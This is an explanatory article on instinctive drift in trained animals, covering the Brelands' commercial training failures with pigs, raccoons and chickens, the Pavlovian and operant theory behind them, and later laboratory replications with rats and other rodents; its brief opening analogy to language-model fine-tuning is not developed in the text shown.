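# Instinctive drift: why trained animals revert to species-typical behavior, and whether language models do something similar

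## Reward training and instinct before 1961

Instinctive drift is the gradual shift of a trained response toward behavior natural to the animal's species, even when the animal loses food as a result. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially in Hot Springs, Arkansas, named it. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes pigs, raccoons and chickens that learned a task for food and then began to root, rub or pound the objects involved. Language models first learn to predict a very large body of text (pretraining) and are then trained further on examples or by reward (fine-tuning). Their earlier behavior may similarly return after fine-tuning.

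The Brelands' report surprised psychologists because the leading American theory of learning gave no reason to expect such failures. The Brelands had built their business on that theory, and Keller Breland had worked with B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist most closely associated with it.

### Two contingencies

A contingency is a rule that links a behavior or a signal to an outcome. Psychologists distinguish the two main kinds of conditioning by their contingencies.

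In operant conditioning, also called instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. For example, a dog may get a biscuit only if it sits. In Pavlovian conditioning, also called classical conditioning, a signal predicts an event that happens whatever the animal does. A dog that drools at the rattle of its food bag has learned that the rattle predicts food, which would come whether or not it drooled. Under an operant contingency for food, P(food | response) is higher than P(food | no response). Under a purely Pavlovian contingency, food is more likely after the signal than at other times, and the animal's behavior doesn't affect these probabilities.

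The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov worked out the second kind with dogs. His group moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the dog's cheek or chin to measure the saliva drop by drop. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) described a dog that had several times been fed immediately after hearing a metronome. When the metronome later beat without food, the dog began to salivate after 9 seconds and produced 11 drops within 45 seconds. It also turned toward the place where its food usually appeared and licked its lips.

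Even the sight of food was a learned signal. Puppies that had drunk only milk for their first months did not salivate when an experimenter showed them bread or meat. They began to salivate at the sight of these foods only after eating them several times.

The order of the stimuli was critical. One of Pavlov's colleagues put acid, which makes saliva flow, into a dog's mouth and presented the smell of vanillin 5 to 10 seconds later. After 427 pairings, the smell alone still had no effect. When he reversed the order and used a different smell, 20 pairings were enough.

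### The lever and its vocabulary

In operant conditioning, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. A biscuit given for sitting is a reinforcer only if it makes the animal sit more often. Shaping builds a response that the animal does not yet make by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the trainer first feeds it for turning toward the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. Extinction is the decline of a learned response once the reinforcer stops coming. A ratio requirement sets how many responses the animal must make for each reinforcer. On a ratio of 2, a raccoon must deposit two coins to eat once.

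A conditioned reinforcer is a signal that strengthens behavior because it has regularly come before another reinforcer, as the click of a feeder comes before food. Pavlov's laboratory had found a related effect. An experimenter showed a dog a black square, waited 15 seconds, and then sounded a metronome that the dog already knew as a food signal, without giving food. The square produced no saliva at first, but several drops by the tenth showing. Pavlov could not add another signal to the chain when it was based on food, but he could add one more when it was based on electric shock.

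Some standard procedures began as accidents. In *A Case History in Scientific Method*, an April 1955 address, Skinner recalled that he got his first extinction curve when a food dispenser jammed. He began to reinforce presses only once a minute because he was running out of homemade food pellets on a Saturday afternoon. The rats settled into a fairly constant rate of pressing, and hungrier rats pressed faster. He discovered the fixed ratio, in which food follows a set number of responses, while trying to design a machine that would keep a rat's hunger steady.

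His choice of the lever was more deliberate. In an earlier apparatus the rat had pushed open a small door to reach its food, and Skinner could not tell how much of this act was part of eating and how much was a separate, learned response. He therefore added an act with only an arbitrary connection to eating, pressing a horizontal bar, which was the first device available. The curves showing how eating slowed over a session had the same properties with the bar as without it, which was modest evidence that the choice of response made no difference. However, Skinner had placed the bar where a rat could conveniently press it.

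### Why a coin is also a signal

Most practical training contains both contingencies at once. One of the Brelands' raccoons, for example, had to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box to get food. That requirement is the operant contingency. But on every successful trial the raccoon also saw, touched and carried the coin shortly before it ate, so the coin predicted food as the metronome did. A short delay between the deposit and the food does not prevent conditioning, since Pavlov obtained conditioned responses even when the signaled event came a minute or more after the signal ended.

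The trainer cannot easily remove this second relation, because the more reliably the raccoon deposits its coins, the more reliably a coin comes before a meal.

Pavlovian signals can produce movements that nobody has reinforced. Pavlov's dog turned its head and licked its lips, though it did not have to do either to be fed. Pavlov took such movements into account only when he had a special reason, partly because saliva was far easier to measure. Skinner's apparatus recorded how often the rat closed a switch, but not how it handled the bar. Neither method was likely to reveal much about what an animal does with a food signal that it can chew, rub or carry away, such as a coin.

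### What the ethologists meant by instinct

Ethologists, most of them zoologists, studied what animals do without a trainer. The best known were Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen. By instinctive behavior they meant organized patterns of action that a species shares, that particular stimuli trigger, and that an animal can perform without learning them. Tinbergen and a colleague, for instance, varied the size, position and appearance of the spot on a gull's bill to learn what makes a newly hatched chick peck at it.

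The psychologist William Verplanck had studied this work at first hand. Verplanck (1955), in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, described an experiment on the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. The male courts a female by zigzagging toward her, and if she follows, he leads her to his nest and swims through it. Experimenters repeatedly showed a male a female inside a glass test tube. Afterwards he was as likely as not to court the tube when it was empty. Verplanck had also heard secondhand that if the experimenter moved the empty tube like a following female, the male would lead it to the nest and swim through. The later steps of courtship had thus transferred to the tube too, although the pairings had involved only the zigzag dance. Verplanck could think of no clear case of such a transfer in the animals psychologists studied, nor of any experiment of theirs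 that would have allowed anyone to observe one.

Verplanck was more critical of the word "innate". He argued that stereotyped form, presence throughout the species, usefulness and resistance to change all fail as tests because some learned behavior meets them too. The remaining test is whether the animal performs the act at its first opportunity, with no earlier chance to learn it, but applying that test requires an experimenter to prove a negative. Verplanck concluded that no meaningful line separates learned from innate behavior. His objection does not dispute that species differ in what they regularly do, and the Brelands' argument depends on little more than that. They deliberately kept the word "instinctive" rather than use "species-specific", because several species may share the same instinctive pattern.

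Ethologists also distinguished appetitive from consummatory behavior. Appetitive behavior is the searching part of a sequence, such as a hungry bird's hunt for insects, and consummatory behavior, such as eating, completes it. The idea goes back to the American zoologist Wallace Craig. According to *The Evolution of Cognition*, he proposed in 1918 that an instinct begins with an internal agitation, an appetite, which keeps the animal active until a consummatory action brings it to rest. Hinde's study of the great tit, *Appetitive Behaviour, Consummatory Act, and the Hierarchical Organisation of Behaviour* (1953), found only a difference of degree between the two. This matters for feeding because an animal may do a good deal between finding food and swallowing it, such as digging it up, shaking it, washing it or breaking it open. Most of what the Brelands' animals did to coins and capsules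 was of this intermediate kind.

Lorenz and Tinbergen had both warned psychologists to learn the instinctive patterns of each new species before trying to predict its behavior. Few American learning theorists were inclined to follow this advice. Mackenzie (1989) wrote in *On Why There Are So Few Comparisons in Comparative Psychology* that psychologists in the 1920s had used instinct to explain so much that behaviorists, who wanted a science of observable behavior, rejected the concept along with mind and consciousness. Herrnstein (1972), in *Nature as Nurture*, placed the change between 1920 and 1935.

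### One set of laws for all animals

American psychologists came to rely on general-process learning theory instead of instinct. This theory held that the same laws of learning apply across species, signals, responses and reinforcers. The psychologist Martin Seligman, who attacked the view in 1970, stated it for operant conditioning, as quoted by Mackenzie: "any emitted response and any reinforcer can be associated with approximately equal facility". Mackenzie, who was also a critic, traced the idea to British philosophers from Hobbes onward, who had held that association could link any idea to any other. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats as they learned to escape from boxes, applied it to animals in 1911 by proposing that any behavior could become connected to any satisfying result. Mackenzie observed that psychologists after Thorndike passed the principle on more as an assumption than as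 a theory.

Breland and Breland later picked out three assumptions that they believed behaviorists had brought in without saying so:

- The animal comes to the laboratory as a virtual blank slate.
- Differences between species are insignificant.
- All responses are about equally conditionable to all stimuli.

Together these would let a trainer apply a rule learned from rats pressing bars to a pig carrying coins, without first finding out what pigs do with small objects near mealtimes.

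Respectable evidence supported each of them. On stimuli, Pavlov wrote that anything in nature an animal can sense could become a conditioned signal. His laboratory had even turned a strong electric shock to the skin into a signal for food. The dogs salivated, smacked their lips and turned toward the feeding place, with no sign of defense and no appreciable change in pulse or breathing. On responses, the evidence came from Skinner's bar-pressing experiments and from shaping, which trainers used to build acts that an animal might never have produced unaided.

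The best-known comparison of species was a set of three curves that Skinner presented in 1955. Each showed one animal's responses under a schedule that alternated between two rules. Under one rule, food followed a fixed number of responses, and the animal responded at a high, constant rate. Under the other, food followed the first response after a fixed time, and the animal responded slowly after each meal and then faster as the next came due. The curves came from a pigeon, a rat and a monkey, and they looked much alike even though the required number of responses, the time intervals and the animals' hunger differed. "Pigeon, rat, monkey, which is which?" Skinner asked. "It doesn't matter." He added that mice, cats, dogs and human children could have supplied further curves.

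These results were real, but they supported a narrower claim than the three assumptions. Skinner granted that the three species had repertoires as different as their anatomies, and the curves matched only after he had allowed for how each animal senses its surroundings and acts on them. The curves show that the timing of food affects the rate of an established response in similar ways across species, but not that every response is equally easy to establish or keeps its form over months of practice. Pavlov had also found a limit to conditioning. His group could not turn a shock into a food signal when it fell on skin directly over bone, and he inferred that a reflex gives way only to one that is stronger and biologically more important.

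Researchers' choice of animals hid other exceptions. Mackenzie argued that they concentrated on rats and pigeons because, if any species and any response would serve, it was sensible to use the most convenient. Verplanck reported that hunger affected feeding so differently in guinea pigs and rats that the familiar relation between hunger and bar pressing was almost impossible to reproduce in guinea pigs.

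Rats could be unruly too. In one experiment that Verplanck described, a black cardboard triangle behind the bar marked five-minute periods when pressing brought no food. When these periods began, most of the 15 rats seized, shook and bit both the bar and the triangle. With practice, most learned to pull the triangle off neatly as soon as it appeared and go back to pressing, whether or not removing it brought the food back. Verplanck wrote that psychologists learn to ignore or prevent such behavior.

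Commercial trainers were less free to ignore what their animals did, but at first the Brelands had no reason to complain. Breland and Breland (1951) reported in *A Field of Applied Animal Psychology* that laboratory principles let them train animals faster and more economically than traditional trainers. Ten years later they described that first report as "wholly affirmative and optimistic".

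## What the Brelands saw

### A business built on food rewards

The Brelands' optimism in 1951 came from four years of commercial success. As students, they had helped Skinner teach pigeons to guide bombs, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *A Brief History*. By 1947 they were running Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company that trained animals for advertisers, fairs and zoos. Renting an act in 1955 cost about $350 plus shipping, according to the University of Akron's *Animal Behavior Enterprises*. That year they opened the IQ Zoo in Hot Springs, where chickens walked tightropes and ducks played drums.

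Their first client was General Mills, which wanted to advertise farm feed. The first performers were two-year-old hens from a neighbor's flock that would otherwise have been killed for stew. One played a five-note tune on a small piano, another tap-danced in costume and shoes, and a third released as many wooden eggs from a nest box as the audience called for, up to eight. An electric hopper dropped a little grain at the right moment. The company sent three sets of these acts around the country with handlers who had received a day or two of instruction. Breland and Breland reported thousands of performances without a failure, apart from occasional sluggish ones that they attributed to ill health or overfeeding. They spent much more time dealing with faulty apparatus than with the animals' behavior.

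Keller's recipe for most animals, as Time's *I.Q. Zoo* reported it, was an immediate reward of food for an action repeated over and over.

It worked with pigs too. In an act called "Priscilla the Fastidious Pig", a pig turned on a radio, ate breakfast at a table, ran a vacuum cleaner, and picked up dirty clothes and put them in a hamper. The last task is much like picking up coins and putting them in a bank, which pig after pig later failed at, yet the Brelands mentioned no trouble with the hamper in 1951. This may be because no pig performed the act for long. Pigs soon grew too large to ship easily, so the company trained a replacement every 3 to 5 months, and the later trouble usually took weeks or months to develop.

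By 1961 the company had trained 38 species and over 6,000 animals, including reindeer, cockatoos, porpoises and whales. The total is a poor measure of how many animals had the chance to drift. By 1951 the Brelands had trained more than 2,500 chicks for a single act, in which the birds ran up a ramp, took a bite of feed and slid off. Each chick began training at about a week old and finished about 10 days later.

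In 1961, the Brelands reported that they had also had failures, which they called "disconcertingly frequent". A teaching page from St. Bonaventure University describes their title, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, as a playful jab at Skinner's 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms*. Misbehavior here means unrewarded behavior that appears during reward training and delays or prevents the reward. The Brelands described five cases in detail.

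### Three chicken acts

In the first case, the trainers wanted a chicken just to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before it ate. More than half of the birds began to scratch at the platform. About another quarter did something else, such as pecking at spots, so at most a quarter stood still. The scratching became more persistent when the trainers lengthened the wait.

The trainers then changed their plans and built an act around the scratching. A bantam chicken came out of a compartment, pulled a rubber loop that started a four-note tune, then stepped onto an 18-inch disc and scratched for 15 seconds until the feeder operated. To the audience, the bird seemed to have turned on a jukebox and started dancing. To get food, it still only had to hold the disc down for 15 seconds. At about two scratches a second, each dance included some 30 unnecessary scratches. The Brelands estimated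 that a chicken might make over 10,000 of them in a working day of about three hours.

In the capsule-vending act, a hen pulled a loop when a light came on, and a plastic capsule with a small toy inside rolled down a slide about 16 inches long. She then had to knock the capsule off the end with one or two straight pecks, which delivered it to the customer and brought her food. Most birds learned this quickly, but about 20% failed. After pecking a few capsules off the slide, these birds began to seize them, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. The birds got no food for these capsules, yet some pulled in over half of the capsules they received.

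The grabbing almost always started after the trainer added the light and the loop, when capsules began to roll toward the bird. Before that, the trainer had set capsules on the slide by hand, and the birds had learned to peck these stationary capsules off reliably. Breland and Breland wrote that "most chickens" started grabbing and shaking when the capsules began to roll, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 20%. Perhaps many birds grabbed at a few capsules and then recovered, or perhaps the phrase referred only to the birds that failed.

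In the baseball act, a chicken worked in a cage about 4 feet long beside a miniature playing field. It could not touch the ball, which was the object that later caused trouble. At one end of the cage the chicken pulled a loop that swung a bat, and at the other end was the feeder. If the ball got past the toy players and hit the back fence, the chicken ran to the feeder and ate. If not, it tried again, so the number of swings per meal varied.

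Chickens did this well until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. As soon as the ball moved, the birds became wildly excited. They jumped onto the field, chased the ball, knocked it to the floor and pecked it in every direction. They had never had access to the ball before, so they had never been fed for chasing it. The cage had hidden this tendency throughout training, and the Brelands had to put the cage back.

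### A raccoon and a series of pigs

The coin-carrying raccoon was tame, had a good appetite, and seemed an eager subject. It easily learned to pick up a single coin for food. The trainers then introduced a 5-inch metal box and required the raccoon to drop the coin inside, which it had trouble doing. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again, and clutched it for several seconds before it dropped it in and got its food.

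The trainers next required two coins for each reward. The raccoon rubbed the coins together for seconds or even minutes, dipping them into the box without releasing them. This behavior grew worse with time although it earned no reward. The Brelands gave up their planned display, in which a raccoon would put money in a piggy bank.

The order of training may partly explain why the raccoon hesitated at first. The trainers had fed it for taking hold of a coin before they required it to let one go, so some clutching might have been left over from the first lesson. The order of training doesn't as easily explain why the raccoon rubbed and dipped the coins, or why it did so more once food depended on releasing them.

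Pigs had no such difficulty at first. The trainers started each pig with one large wooden coin close to the bank and worked up to four or five coins for each reward, with the bank several feet away. Early on, a pig would run to a coin, carry it quickly to the bank, drop it in and go back for the next. Over weeks or months it slowed down. It might still run eagerly to each coin, but on the way back it would repeatedly drop the coin, root at it and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins about 6 feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. The same problem developed in one pig after another.

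The Brelands also listed several minor cases without describing them in detail:

- Hamsters in a glass case stopped working after four or five rewards.
- Porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to handle.
- Cats would not leave the area of the feeder, and rabbits would not go to it.
- Many species were very hard to train to vocalize for food, and the trainers had problems getting a cow to kick.
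- Hoofed animals did not work appreciably harder when they were hungrier.

These cases are of different kinds. A whale that swallows a ball may be treating it as food, as the hens seemed to do with the capsules. A hamster that stops after five rewards may no longer be hungry. In 1951 the Brelands had already asked other psychologists what reward would keep a hamster working for several hours without satisfying its hunger.

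### Why laziness was a poor explanation

The Brelands first guessed that the pigs had low drive, meaning that they were not hungry enough to hurry. This was close to their diagnosis of the sluggish hens in 1951. If they were right, making the pigs hungrier should have made them work faster, as it had made Skinner's rats press the bar faster. Instead, the Brelands reported, greater hunger made the rooting stronger.

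The pigs' behavior on each trip also suggests that laziness didn't cause the delay. They ran eagerly to fetch the next coin and slowed down only on the way back, when they had a coin in their mouths. Rooting and tossing the coin took more effort than carrying it, which the Brelands regarded as a violation of the "law of least effort", the idea that animals settle on the easiest way to get a reward.

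If hunger strengthens rooting, the trainer's usual remedy of cutting food could start a vicious circle in which a slower pig earns less food, becomes hungrier and roots even more. The Brelands did not test for this. They did not say how far they had cut the pigs' food, and they described no comparison pigs kept at a constant level of hunger. The rooting was already getting worse every day, so its later increase could have come from further practice as well as from hunger. The observation is good evidence against laziness, because hunger failed to restore the pigs' performance, but weaker evidence that hunger makes the rooting worse.

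### The principle and the cases it fits

The Brelands summed up their principle as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". In their fuller version, an animal with strong instinctive behaviors "in the area of the conditioned response" will drift toward them "after continued running". The learned behavior suffers, and the animal may get its food late or not at all.

The Brelands matched four of the five cases to how each species finds or prepares food. Chickens and their relatives scratch the ground before they eat and hammer at seed pods and insects. A raccoon's rubbing and "washing" may take the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root and shake things when they feed. The Brelands did not say which natural behavior the ball-chasing chickens were showing, although chasing a small moving object could plausibly be part of hunting insects.

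The phrase "after continued running" fits some of the cases better than others. It fits the pigs best, because they performed the whole task well for weeks before they declined and got less food as a result. The raccoon struggled from the moment the box appeared, so it would be wrong to say that it deposited coins smoothly and later deteriorated. Its rubbing did get worse over time, though, and in that respect it drifted.

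The capsule hens began to fail after only a few successes with the full apparatus, and the baseball chickens changed abruptly when the Brelands removed the cage. Both changes were faster than the word "drift" suggests. Like the pigs, these birds directed their effort at an object connected with food instead of performing the trained act.

The dancing chicken differs from the other cases because it lost no food. Scratching kept the bird on the disc, as required, and the food came after 15 seconds whether it scratched or stood still. The scratching is not misbehavior by the definition given earlier, since it didn't delay or forfeit the reward. The Brelands allowed that it might be an example of what Skinner had called superstition, in which an animal repeats whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. They wrote that they placed the case first to whet the appetite of psychologists who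 would want to explain it that way. They did not think superstition could explain the other four cases so easily.

### How the trainers worked around it

The simplest way to keep drift from spoiling an act was to choose one that the animal would drift toward anyway. The dancing chicken came about by accident, but the company later used the same approach deliberately. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences*, the IQ Zoo seldom trained animals to do anything new to them. A duck, for example, dabbles in water for food, and it appears to play a guitar when it dabbles across the strings.

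When the trainers could not use the natural behavior, they could sometimes block it, as they did with the cage in the baseball game. They could also rely on the animals that did not misbehave. About four in five chickens managed the capsule task, and the University of Central Arkansas lists a vending chicken among the IQ Zoo's exhibits.

The company could also give the task to a different species. Some of its piggy-bank shows featured pigs and others featured rabbits, according to the University of Akron's *ABE Collection at the Center for the History of Psychology*. Atlas Obscura's *The Experimental Zoo Where Parrots Rollerskated and Chickens Played Baseball* describes one of these rabbits, Buck the Bunny, who picked up coins in his mouth and dropped them into a bank in commercials for Coast Federal Savings. Neither source explains why the company chose rabbits, so it may have picked them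 for their looks. Still, the rabbits' success shows that some animals can keep carrying coins to a bank for food. Rabbits mostly graze, and they have less need than pigs or raccoons to dig up their food or rub it clean.

The company also used raccoons that played basketball instead of handling coins, performing at the IQ Zoo, according to the University of Central Arkansas. A raccoon has to let go of the ball to score, so raccoons can learn to release an object, at least under some conditions.

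The Brelands thought theory was still necessary despite such remedies. After 14 years of training, they concluded that nobody could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instinctive patterns, evolutionary history and ecological niche. They said ethology had recently done more for their practical control of animals than reports from American learning laboratories had. They also announced a new framework for the science that would start from evolution and instinct. Keller died in 1965, and the couple's book about their work, *Animal Behavior* (Breland and Breland, 1966), appeared the next year. It was out of print for decades until a publisher reissued it in 2018, with an introduction by Robert Bailey, an animal trainer whom Marian had married in 1976.

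Marian said in a 2001 interview, reported by CattleDog Publishing, that the 1961 paper was not a rejection of operant conditioning, though many readers, and at first Skinner, had taken it for one. She and Keller had meant that psychologists needed to look at what other animals did and had forgotten how. Marian and Robert Bailey made a similar criticism in *Misbehavior* (1993), writing that many proponents of behavior analysis, the field that grew out of Skinner's work, had failed to recognize how much differences between species matter. The company's history supports her account. Animal Behavior Enterprises kept using reinforcement for decades after 1961 and eventually trained more than 15,000 animals.

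### Gaps in the evidence

The Brelands argued that their diagnosis needed no subtle statistics, because anyone could see that the animals were not doing what they had learned to do. This is partly fair, since a problem that recurs in pig after pig, and in about a fifth of the chickens on one task, is unlikely to come from a few odd individuals. But the Brelands were trainers reporting on their work, which they had not set up as an experiment.

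The Brelands had no control groups. To find out whether the food training caused the rooting, they would have needed pigs that handled the same coins without earning food. Pigs root at many things, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the behavior came from the coins' connection with food and how much from having something loose to push around. The baseball case comes closest to an experiment, since the same birds played with the cage and without it, but that comparison shows only what had been holding the birds back.

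The Brelands also did not report systematic counts. They gave percentages for two of the chicken acts but not the number of birds those percentages were based on. They described a single raccoon and did not say how many pigs they had trained with coins or whether any of them never developed the problem. They gave no figures for the baseball chickens.

The Brelands picked their five cases "more or less at random" from what they called a great number of such experiences. Those experiences were all failures, so the cases cannot show how often training for food breaks down in general. In stating their fuller principle, the Brelands also did not say how to measure the strength of an instinctive behavior, or how to decide in advance whether it lies "in the area of" a trained one. A trainer who read the paper would have good reason to be wary of giving a pig a coin, but could not work out from it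 why Priscilla had managed with the laundry.

As training progressed, a pig had to deliver more coins for each meal and carry them farther, while it also matured and gained months of practice. Because these conditions changed together, the Brelands' account doesn't show whether a pig that carried one coin a short distance for each meal would also have begun to root.

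## Misbehavior reproduced in the laboratory

In a laboratory, psychologists can change one condition at a time, which the Brelands could not do while training pigs for paying customers. Several researchers repeated the coin task on a small scale, using rats instead of pigs and raccoons, and ball bearings instead of coins.

### Food, water and nylon balls

Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978), in *A study of misbehavior*, trained rats to obtain ball bearings and drop them into a hole for food or water. The ball was a token, an object that an animal exchanges for a reward. Like the raccoon with its coin, the rat had to let go of the ball to get anything. Many rats were slow to deliver the balls and often tried to chew them first. Chewing earned nothing and delayed the reward, so it was misbehavior in the Brelands' sense. The experiment also showed misbehavior in rats, whose bar pressing had supplied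 much of the evidence for general laws of learning.

Boakes and colleagues then ran four experiments with the same rats to find out what slowed deliveries. Rats working for food tended to take longer than rats working for water, although the task was the same. If the rats had merely found a ball awkward to release, or had liked having something to gnaw, they should have been about as slow when they worked for water. The difference suggests that the delay depended partly on which reward they earned by delivering the ball.

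Deliveries also slowed when the experimenters replaced the ball bearings with nylon balls. Neither the task nor the reward had changed, so the new balls must have caused the slowdown. Nylon may be more pleasant to chew than metal, or the rats may have spent more time on the nylon balls because they were unfamiliar.

Hunger had no such effect. Delivery time did not change when the experimenters varied how long the rats went without food or water, or how much they received just before a session. Other measures of the rats' performance did change, so the treatment evidently affected them. Because hungrier rats did not deliver the balls faster, this result fits the Brelands' argument that laziness does not explain the misbehavior. But it does not support their further claim that hunger strengthened the pigs' rooting. Delivery time might not reveal such an effect if hungrier rats chewed for longer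 but also moved faster between the ball and the hole.

The four earlier experiments all used the same rats, so habits from one could have affected the next. Boakes and colleagues therefore ran a final experiment with untrained rats and got similar results. They concluded that the operant contingency for dropping the ball was competing with the ball's Pavlovian role as a signal for food.

They could not explain why earlier researchers who used tokens had not reported the same trouble. *Token Reinforcement*, an article from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, traces this research back to the 1930s, when chimpanzees earned coin-like tokens that they could exchange for food. In the 1960s and 1970s, rats pressed levers for marbles that they could exchange in the same way. One possible reason is that the researchers were interested in how fast the rats pressed for marbles, and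 a count of lever presses doesn't show what a rat does with a marble once it has one.

### Whether trainers reward misbehavior by accident

A skeptic could still blame the training. If a trainer shaping a rat is slightly late with the food, or too generous, the rat may be chewing the ball when the food arrives. The trainer would then have taught chewing by mistake, as an ordinary operant response. The same objection applies to the raccoon's clutching.

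Midgley, Lea and Kirby (1989), in *Algorithmic Shaping and Misbehavior in the Acquisition of Token Deposit by Rats*, tested this idea by having a computer program, rather than a trainer, decide when to give food. An experimenter watched each rat and entered a code whenever it did something likely to lead toward dropping a ball down a hole in the floor. The program then chose whether to reward that response, using rules that imitated what trainers are thought to do when they shape an animal by hand.

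The program successfully trained 8 of 10 rats in the first experiment and all 5 in the second, where the median number of sessions was the same as for a comparison group that people had shaped in the usual way. The rats still handled and chewed the balls excessively in both experiments. Because the program controlled the rewards, Midgley and colleagues could show that this happened even though the responses involved were bringing less food. If accidental rewards had been maintaining the chewing, it should have faded as those rewards became rarer.

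The result weakens the skeptic's explanation but does not rule it out. The responses earned less food, but they still earned some, and a person still had to judge what the rat was doing before the program could act. A rat that chews a ball and then drops it also eats soon afterward, so food may strengthen the chewing as well as the drop. The comparison between food and water helps answer this last objection. A rat that chewed a ball before dropping it for water also got its reward soon afterward, yet rats tended to deliver the ball faster for water than for food. The objection holds only if food was a stronger reward than water for these rats.

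### When the ball only predicts food

In the deposit task, a rat has to pick up the ball, so some handling is required. A better test is to roll the ball past the rat and deliver food afterward, whatever the rat does. Any increase in handling must then come from the ball's connection with food.

William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, studied rats in this way with two colleagues, Wahl and King, in 1982. According to Arnet's 2019 biographical article, *William Timberlake*, he had written his dissertation on the general activity of rats, continuously recording what they did instead of counting a single response. The ball-bearing experiments needed similar records, with an observer noting whether a rat approached the ball, touched it, or took it in its mouth.

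*Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey* (Timberlake and Washburne, 1989) summarized the findings of this and related experiments. Laboratory rats that had never met live prey chased a rolling ball bearing that predicted food, seized it, carried it off, bit it and turned it in their forepaws, much as rats do with insects. Pairing the ball with food increased these contacts even though the rats did not have to touch it to get the food.

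Timberlake and Washburne then tried the procedure on seven other rodent species, which they ranked by how much animal food each eats in the wild. They first dropped a live cricket into the home cages of six animals of each species. Then they gave four other animals of each species ten ball bearings a day, about a minute apart. Each ball was 8 millimeters across and took 3.7 seconds to roll down a channel in the floor and out through a hole beside a food tray.

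The animals went through four main phases in the same order:

- For 4 days the ball rolled through and no food followed.
- For 10 days a food pellet arrived whenever a ball left the box, whatever the animal had done.
- For 12 days the animal got a pellet only if it had touched the ball with its nose, mouth or paws.
- For 14 days the balls continued without food.

The table shows the percentage of balls the animals touched near the end of each phase and the percentage of each species that killed the cricket.

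| Species, from most to least carnivorous | Killed the cricket | Ball alone | Ball then food | Touch required | Food stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| California mouse | 100% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
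| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Cotton rat | 0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first phase provides a comparison that the Brelands' account lacked. Some of the animals touched the ball before it had any connection to food, and the more carnivorous species generally did so more often.

In the second phase, Timberlake and Washburne were surprised that these animals, unlike rats, did not consistently touch the ball more once it predicted food. They had still learned to use the ball as a signal to go and wait for the pellet. In every species except the cotton rat, the animals had their heads in the food tray on more than half of the trials while the ball was still rolling, compared with 10% or fewer before. A moving object that predicts food therefore does not always draw an animal toward it, even in a species that readily kills crickets.

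Timberlake and Washburne suspected that the balls came too close together for consistent hunting and were too big and heavy to pass for prey unless the animal had to touch them. They did not test this by varying the interval or the size of the ball.

### What the touch requirement brought out

Once food depended on a touch, the four more carnivorous species touched the ball far more often. That increase is not misbehavior, because touching now earned food. But a brief touch with the nose would have been enough, and many of the animals did much more.

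California mice repeatedly lunged at the ball with their paws outstretched, bit it, and sat up to chew it. Deer mice and white-footed mice crept toward it with narrowed eyes and wrinkled noses, pounced, pinned it and bit it. These animals had no experience with prey, yet they treated the ball much as others of their species treated a cricket. The observer did not know what the species ate or how they had responded to crickets, so her expectations are unlikely to explain the resemblance.

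The animals' responses to the ball did not fully match their responses to crickets. Grasshopper mice caught moving crickets with some combination of paws, mouth and body, but they usually picked up the ball with their mouths. They were the quickest to eat a cricket, taking about 9 seconds on average, but touched the ball less often than the other three carnivorous species. Timberlake and Washburne suggested that a specialized hunter may soon notice that a ball moves too regularly and cannot be eaten. The two grasshopper mice that showed the least interest in the ball had interacted with it more after 5 days of conditioning than after 12.

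Gerbils and spiny mice had the opposite problem. They seldom touched the ball, even though touching it was the only way to get food. On about a third of the trials they had their heads in the food tray instead, much like the Brelands' cats, which would not leave the feeder. Gradual shaping raised contacts to 30–40% of trials in two gerbils but did not noticeably help the spiny mice, cotton rats or grasshopper mice. The cotton rats were probably afraid. They had moved about and eaten normally before the balls and crickets appeared, but rarely did either afterward, even over more than a month of training.

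When the food stopped, the four carnivorous species kept touching the ball, and by the end of 140 balls without a pellet they were still touching between 35% and 53% of them. Chasing and biting a small moving object may be rewarding in itself for these animals, or the habit may just have been slow to extinguish. To tell which, the experimenters would have needed to measure how long the same animals kept up an unrelated response, such as pressing a lever, after it stopped earning food.

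With only four animals per species, each species' percentage is imprecise. The deer mice's average of 57.5%, for example, has a standard error of about 20 points. The difference between the four more carnivorous species and the other three is much more reliable, and Timberlake and Washburne found it in approaches as well as contacts. This difference supports the Brelands' view that a trainer needs to know how a species finds its food.

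### Gerbils at a lever

Mongolian gerbils develop something like misbehavior even when they work a lever instead of handling a loose object. Experimenters shaped gerbils to press with both paws, then kept them on much the same ratio requirement for a long time. Almost all of the gerbils began to scratch and bite the lever and to scratch the chamber wall. Albino rats whose ratio requirement gradually rose and fell kept pressing with one or two paws throughout.

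Other gerbils received no shaping and had to learn to work the lever on their own. Scratching and biting soon became their main method too, so the order in which the first gerbils had learned things was not the cause.

Whether the animal loses food through such behavior depends on the rule for earning it. Under a ratio requirement, the gerbils scratched and bit the lever, which produced a high rate of responses and brought food quickly. When the experimenters switched to a rule that rewarded only slow responding, the gerbils scratched the wall and floor beside the lever instead, and they responded more slowly, as the new rule required. In both cases the natural behavior was compatible with earning food, like the scratching of the Brelands' dancing chicken.

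### How common it is, and whether it comes late

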